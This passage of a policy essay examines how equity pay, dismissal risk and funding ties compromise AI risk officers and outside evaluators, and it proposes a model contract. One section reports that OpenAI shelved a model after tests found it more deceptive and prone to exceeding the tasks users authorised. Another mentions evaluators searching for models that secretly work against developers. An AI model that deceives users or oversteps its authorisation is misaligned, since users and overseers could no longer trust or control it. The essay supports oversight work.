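Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused. He said he was giving up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and bore Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise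 it.

A threat can work even if no one carries it out. If someone with $2 million of vested shares saw a 5 per cent chance of losing them for criticising OpenAI, their expected loss from speaking out would be $100,000. But the agreements applied to departing employees. They show how OpenAI tried to control what people said publicly after they left, but they don't show that anyone at the company rated a model as safer than they believed it to be. No one can count the people who would have spoken out without the agreements.

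Share ownership may also have affected the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's independent directors, who held no equity in the company, fired him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his removal put the sale at risk. Investors also pressed for his return. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

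Employees also had other reasons to want Altman back, including loyalty and fear that the company would collapse. A later review found that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. Still, the directors could legally fire the chief executive but could not run OpenAI without its employees, which is a warning for anyone who wants disinterested people to oversee a company whose staff are paid in shares.

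### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

People who own shares in an AI developer do sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

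This is good evidence against the claim that equity pay always silences risk staff. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if caution were very expensive. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, only about six weeks after it had planned to have a new flagship model out. Shelving the earlier model may also have been in shareholders' interest, because customers would have disliked a model that deceived them or exceeded its instructions.

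Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview supports a similar conclusion. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and the company gave access only to selected users. Anthropic's prospectus also warns investors that it may put its mission ahead of their returns. But the founders kept control of the company and could sell the model to the selected users. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the technology policy scholar Sarah Kreps said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

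A stronger test would compare how similar risk officers, some with shares and some without, assessed the same models. No developer has published such a comparison. The known cases are also a biased sample, because companies announce the models they hold back for safety reasons, but there is no record when an employee decides not to give a warning.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to regulating the incentives of AI risk staff. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter asks companies to make a senior person, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for supporting and monitoring the management of severe risks. That person must not also be in charge of research or product development. If Anthropic gave this role to its Responsible Scaling Officer, Kaplan,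 his other job as chief science officer would be hard to reconcile with the rule.

Under the code, companies should also promote a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include incentives and independence for risk staff that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. But it does not specify the incentives, so a company could pay its risk officers mostly in shares and argue that this made them care about its long-term future. The EU's rules for banks, by contrast, specify what a risk officer's bonus may depend on.

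The main American state laws on advanced AI do not regulate how companies pay their risk staff. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe their internal governance. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on safety plans and incident reporting.

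California's law protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, or punish them for doing so. An officer who lost a bonus for making such a report could sue. But the law does not protect an officer whose shares lose value because the company took their advice and delayed a model.

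## What public-style pay for an AI risk officer would require

An AI developer could employ its risk officer on terms like those of a judge or a nuclear regulator, with a fixed salary, no shares in the industry and protection from dismissal. Several writers and Anthropic have argued that at least some of the people who judge a model's safety should own no shares in its developer. They have said less about dismissal, which can cost an officer more than a fall in the share price.

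### Proposals to take away the shares

The most direct proposal is Adam Scholl's *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024). Scholl objected that the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release receive much of their pay in shares, and proposed paying them in cash instead. In the discussion under the post, the most obvious candidates for cash pay were company leaders, safety staff and "red teams", who attack models to find their faults.

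In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders asks only that people without a conflict of interest take part in the most dangerous decisions, so that developers do not leave those decisions entirely to people with vast amounts of money or power at stake.

Two other proposals cover outside auditors and evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a plan for independent audits of AI developers, recommends that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit. Other members of the audit team could keep their shares if they disclosed them. This exception is a compromise, because the field is small and many of its experts own shares in the leading developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that outsiders who assess its models should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

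Anthropic does not hold its own Responsible Scaling Officer, the co-founder Jared Kaplan, to that standard.

These proposals would not by themselves stop a chief executive from firing a risk officer who gave unwelcome advice.

### A model contract

No developer is known to offer the hypothetical contract below, and nobody appears to have proposed it as a whole. Most of its clauses adapt existing rules for public officials or banks.

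| Clause | Terms | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1 million a year in cash, rising only with inflation; no bonus or shares | Federal judges |
| Existing shares | The officer sells them, or exchanges them for a fixed sum, before starting | NRC and FDA |
| Holdings ban | No financial interest in the employer, its rivals, its main suppliers or its large investors | NRC and FDA |
| Family | The ban covers a spouse and minor children | NRC, FDA and the Fed |
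| Term | Five years, with no second term | Fed governors |
| Dismissal | Only for misconduct, incapacity or serious neglect, after notice and a hearing, by directors who own no shares | Fed governors |
| Severance | All remaining salary after a dismissal without cause, minus earnings from other work | None |
| Later jobs | A year of paid leave at the end; no other job with the employer for two years | Fed governors and bank examiners |
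| Disagreement | The board may overrule the officer, but only in writing and with reasons | New Zealand's inflation target |

The officer would assess every major model before the company trained it further or released it, and would have no role in research, products or sales. Existing posts are not always defined this clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored developers' safety policies, found it unclear whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the decision-makers or an independent check on them.

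The officer would have to sell any shares in the employer before starting, because an officer who instead recused themselves from decisions about the employer's models would have nothing to do.

The contract could borrow the FDA's 10 per cent test, because a list of forbidden companies would soon be out of date in such a fast-moving industry. The ban would cover any company that develops advanced models, or that gets at least a tenth of its sales from supplying chips or computing power for them. Nvidia would clearly meet the test. An investor with many other businesses might not, so the contract would also name the employer's large investors. The ban would include short positions, as the NRC's does.

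The family clause cannot deal with every interest. Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI policy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. When Scholl asked whether he was doing anything about the money he stood to lose if AI development paused, Karnofsky (2024) replied in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He added that selling would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. A developer should therefore not appoint a risk officer whose spouse helps to run the company, whatever the couple own.

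The officer would have to be limited to one term, because hoping for a second would give them a reason to please whoever could grant it, as the studies of state judges suggest. The directors who vote on a dismissal would also need to be financially disinterested. Anthropic requires this of its trustees but not of its directors.

### The cost of blocking a release

An officer who holds $10 million of the employer's shares might believe that a new model needs several more months of work. If the officer recommended the delay and it cut the share price by 5 per cent, the officer would lose $500,000.

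The company could remove this incentive by having the officer sell the shares and replacing further awards with $1 million a year in cash for five years. The officer would then lose nothing if the delay lowered the share price. But the chief executive might still fire the officer for recommending the delay. If doing so carried a 30 per cent chance of dismissal with three years of pay left, the expected loss would be 0.30 × 3 × $1 million, or $900,000, nearly twice the financial pressure that the company had removed.

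This doesn't make the shares harmless, because an officer who owns shares can also lose the job. With the same salary and the same chance of dismissal, that officer would face both losses, or $1.4 million in all. The general formula is:

expected loss = (value of shares × fall in price) + chance of dismissal × (remaining salary − severance)

| Shares owned | Fall in share price | Chance of dismissal | Years left | Severance | Expected loss |
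|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | 0% | 3 | None | $500,000 |
| $10 million | 20% | 0% | 3 | None | $2,000,000 |
| $10 million | 5% | 30% | 3 | None | $1,400,000 |
| None | 5% | 30% | 3 | None | $900,000 |
| None | 5% | 10% | 3 | None | $300,000 |
| None | 5% | 30% | 1 | None | $300,000 |
| None | 5% | 30% | 3 | $1 million | $600,000 |
| None | 5% | 30% | 3 | $3 million | $0 |

When the officer has three years left in the term, a 17 per cent chance of dismissal creates about as much pressure as the original shares did. Selling the shares matters more when the officer owns a lot of them or when a delay would hurt the company badly. Protection from dismissal matters more early in the term, when the officer has more salary to lose.

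Severance of $3 million removes the expected loss completely, but it overcompensates an officer who can quickly find another job. If the new job paid $600,000 a year, dismissal without severance would cost the officer $1.2 million over three years instead of $3 million. With full severance, the officer would gain $1.8 million by being fired and might try to provoke it. The model contract therefore deducts earnings from other work from the severance.

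Severance also does little to keep the officer in the post. A company that expected to lose $1 billion from a delay might pay $3 million to remove the officer who recommended it. The officer could give honest advice without fear of losing money, but the company could replace them with someone more agreeable before the next model. The limits on dismissal are meant to prevent this, but they are harder to enforce than a severance payment.

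### Selling the shares

Employees of an unlisted company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, and OpenAI has in the past refused to let at least one employee donate shares or give them to a colleague. The developer could solve this by buying the officer's shares at a recent independent valuation. If it were short of cash, it could promise to pay a fixed sum on fixed dates instead. The officer would then care whether the company stayed solvent but would gain nothing from a higher share price.

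Listed shares are easier to sell but raise the risk of insider trading. An officer who has just learned that a model failed a safety test generally cannot sell until the public knows. Executives of listed American companies can commit in advance to a schedule of sales, but they must wait at least 90 days before the first one, a delay that works much like the Fed's 45-day notice. Having a new officer sell before seeing any confidential test results is simpler, though someone promoted from within the company may already have confidential information.

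If the officer cannot sell their stake, they could hedge it. Banks forbid this, but a developer that wants a disinterested officer should allow a hedge that cancels the whole stake and no more.

Tax is a bigger obstacle to selling shares for a company employee than for a government official, who can defer it with a certificate of divestiture. If the officer's $10 million of shares were worth $6 million when the officer came to own them, and the officer paid income tax on them then, selling now would produce a taxable gain of $4 million. At the top federal and Californian rates, about 37 per cent combined, the tax would be about $1.5 million.

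The developer would not need to compensate the officer for the full tax bill, because the officer would probably have sold eventually and owed the tax anyway. If the officer sells five years early and money earns 5 per cent a year, paying the tax early costs the officer about $320,000. Founders would owe more tax, because their shares cost them almost nothing. Congress could extend the certificate to AI risk officers, but it would first have to define the post, and companies might give the title to executives who wanted the tax break.

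The officer must then invest the proceeds, and a broad American index fund is heavily invested in AI companies. Suppose they make up a third of a fund in which the officer has $5 million. If one developer's delay cut their share prices by an average of 0.5 per cent, the officer would lose about $8,300, which is small enough to ignore. But if the officer's findings led to an industry-wide pause and AI shares fell by 30 per cent, the officer would lose $500,000, as much as in the original example. An officer whose advice could affect the whole industry should hold government bonds or a fund that excludes AI companies.

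### Dismissal and later jobs under American law

Most American employees work "at will", meaning an employer can fire them at any time for almost any reason. Companies can give up this right in a contract, and many senior executives negotiate severance. But if a company breaks its promise, a court will usually award money and rarely order the company to rehire the executive. An ordinary contract that allows firing only for cause therefore gives much weaker protection than Lisa Cook has had at the Fed, where a court order has kept her in office during her lawsuit.

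A developer could strengthen the clause by writing the procedure for removing the officer into its bylaws and requiring its disinterested directors to approve any change to that procedure. It could also promise to tell regulators and the public why an officer left, as the Basel Committee recommends for banks. Only legislation could give the officer a right to stay that the company could not later buy out or remove by amendment.

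The limit on later jobs faces a different legal problem. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, which refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The model contract therefore doesn't forbid the officer to work for a rival after the year of paid leave. During the leave, the officer would remain an employee on full pay, with no access to new information, and would have to resign and give up that pay to start work elsewhere.

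The developer can more easily restrict itself. It could promise not to give the officer another job for two years, which would prevent moves like Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's from Anthropic's trust to its management.

### Pay gaps and loyalty

Public-style terms need not mean public-sector pay. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares salaries for senior technical posts in Europe, before any shares:

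| Employer | Annual salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models | $126,000–$175,000 |
| Leading AI companies | $241,000–$422,000, with some posts above $724,000 |

A cash salary of $1 million would exceed all of these, but shares can rise in value. If an employee's $600,000 award triples, it is worth $1.8 million. A fixed salary can't grow that way, so a developer would probably have to pay more in cash than the shares would have been worth when awarded.

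One person in the discussion of Scholl's post estimated that large developers paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year in 2024, about two thirds of it in shares. Replacing those shares with cash would cost about $600 million a year for 1,000 employees. But another participant replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. For 20 risk staff, the cost would be $12 million a year, which a company that spends billions on computing can afford. Moving between risk work and other jobs may be a greater difficulty, because people would find it awkward if each move meant selling or forgoing shares.

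Joe Carlsmith faced this choice when he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, a move he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). When Scholl asked why he was comfortable taking shares, Carlsmith agreed that they could bias him but said he planned to accept them for now, partly for his family's security and partly to give money away. He distinguished between paying safety staff the same amount in cash and expecting them to refuse shares without compensation. Refusing shares without compensation would be a large pay cut and might push able researchers towards making models more powerful. The model contract avoids this problem only if the cash salary is high enough.

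Giving up shares may change what officers believe as well as what they are willing to say, as the experiment with Indian loan officers suggests. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked people to estimate a company's value while acting for its buyer or its seller. The participants' private estimates favoured their own side even when they were paid for accuracy, so they apparently believed what they reported. An officer with shares might therefore sincerely underestimate a model's dangers. But the result also suggests that belonging to a side can bias people who own no shares. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion with Carlsmith thought friends and colleagues distorted their judgement far more than shares did; someone replied that people often fail to notice what influences them. Saunders doubts that people who have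 spent years building something can think critically about its dangers. Selling the shares would probably help, but it would not undo years of loyalty, and nobody has tested how much difference it makes at an AI developer.

### Objections to disinterested risk officers

One objection is that an officer with shares has good reason to protect the company from a disaster. Bank executives are paid in shares for this reason, but the approach works poorly when the danger is unlikely and delay is expensive. The officer in the earlier example has $10 million of shares and would lose $500,000 from a delay. If releasing the model brings a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would make the shares worthless, the officer's expected loss from the release is $100,000. The officer would be financially better off delaying only if the chance of catastrophe were above 5 per cent. The officer's potential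 loss also excludes harm to anyone outside the company.

A commenter on Scholl's post supported cash pay but raised an objection to it. Colleagues may take a warning more seriously if the person giving it will also lose money. They may also trust evaluators who share their financial stake and distrust a separate group that seems to belong to a rival "AI safety" tribe. A reply argued that a company should act on the estimated risk, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the warning cost them. The commenter agreed in principle but did not expect AI companies to do this in practice.

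Another disadvantage of the signal is that if officers lose something by giving warnings, they will give fewer of them, and their assurances that a model is safe will be less convincing. Most models are released, so the public hears many more assurances than warnings.

Other participants suggested paying for good results. One idea was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Another was to pay evaluators nothing until they were proved right, then give them an enormous prize. The second plan would exclude anyone without savings and leave the rest vulnerable to other offers of money. Under either plan, someone would also have to decide, perhaps decades later, whether a particular officer's judgement had contributed to the outcome.

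Disinterested people may also know too little to make safe decisions. ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* warns that unsafe decisions can come from failing to recognise a danger as well as from a conflict of interest, and that giving power to people without conflicts addresses only the second cause. This objection is weaker against a risk officer than against trustees and outside directors, because the company can recruit a risk officer from its own technical staff.

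A protected officer might be too cautious. If an AI model the officer approved caused a disaster, everyone would know whom to blame, but few people would notice the benefits lost by delaying a safe one. The model contract therefore lets the board overrule the officer in writing. It also treats a persistent failure to finish assessments as neglect, so an officer could not block releases by doing nothing. Directors would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

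The opposite danger is that managers would ignore the officer, as HBOS's managers often ignored their risk staff. They could withhold test results, ask for an assessment two days before a launch, or split a major release into small updates that did not require an assessment. The contract would need to give the officer access to all test results and a minimum time to review them, and to define a major model by its abilities rather than its name. Even then, founders, investors and suppliers of computing power would keep the informal influence that ECGI describes.

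### Outside evaluators

A developer could instead leave some of the judgement to people it does not employ. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. By October, Anthropic had started to give this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

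METR has stricter rules on money than the developers have for their own risk staff. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests. It tries to reduce its conflicts of interest, and its reports on companies disclose those that remain. *Frontier AI Auditing* would add public registers of conflicts, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling a developer services other than audits.

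Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's independence from company money is not enough. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot end its supervisor's access. METR could lose its access by criticising Anthropic too harshly, so it faces a version of the dismissal problem in the worked example, though its staff would keep their salaries.

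Other evaluators depend on developers for money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many evaluators are small, which makes them especially vulnerable to this dependence. An evaluator that gets $2 million of its $5 million income from one developer would lose 40 per cent of its income if that developer left. If 20 developers paid into a common fund and a separate body chose the evaluators, no single developer could impose that loss.

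In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that they got less access than Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

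A ban on owning a developer's shares may not be enough, because an evaluator's owners could also make a fortune by selling their company to the developer. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. A conflict rule could bar developers from buying their evaluators for several years after an assessment.

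Evaluators are also scarce. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, reports that METR offers salaries of up to $503,000. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says in the article that it can raise the money it needs but cannot find enough people. METR had 35 staff at the time. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports similar worries among researchers who want the law to require outside audits. Strict conflict rules would shrink the pool further, at least until more people trained for the work.

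In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring audits of whether developers keep their own promises. A stronger proposal in Massachusetts would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that developers disagree about the proposal. Developers would hire the evaluators, so the law would need rules on fees and dismissal to keep the evaluators independent. Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) reports that the state Senate has passed the proposal, but the House's version leaves it out. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

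### Government inspectors and trustees

Government inspectors would have the authority that METR lacks. A developer could not fire them, stop their pay or end their access, and existing conflict-of-interest rules would limit the shares they could own. But governments struggle to compete for technical staff, as the EU AI Office's salaries show. In the United States, Irwin found that most people working on outside audits expect a government body to be too slow and too exposed to politics. A levy on developers could pay for higher salaries, but it would not protect an agency's leaders, whom the president can probably now dismiss at will. Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a bill that would have the government do some of the evaluations until there are enough outside auditors.

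| | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|
| Officer on the model contract | The developer | Disinterested directors, for cause |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, mainly | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Government inspectors | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The government |
| Anthropic's trustees | Anthropic | The other trustees |

Trustees meet too seldom to do a risk officer's job of examining every model, but they could protect the officer by deciding whether a proposed dismissal was for cause. But Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so their membership could change several times during an officer's five-year term.
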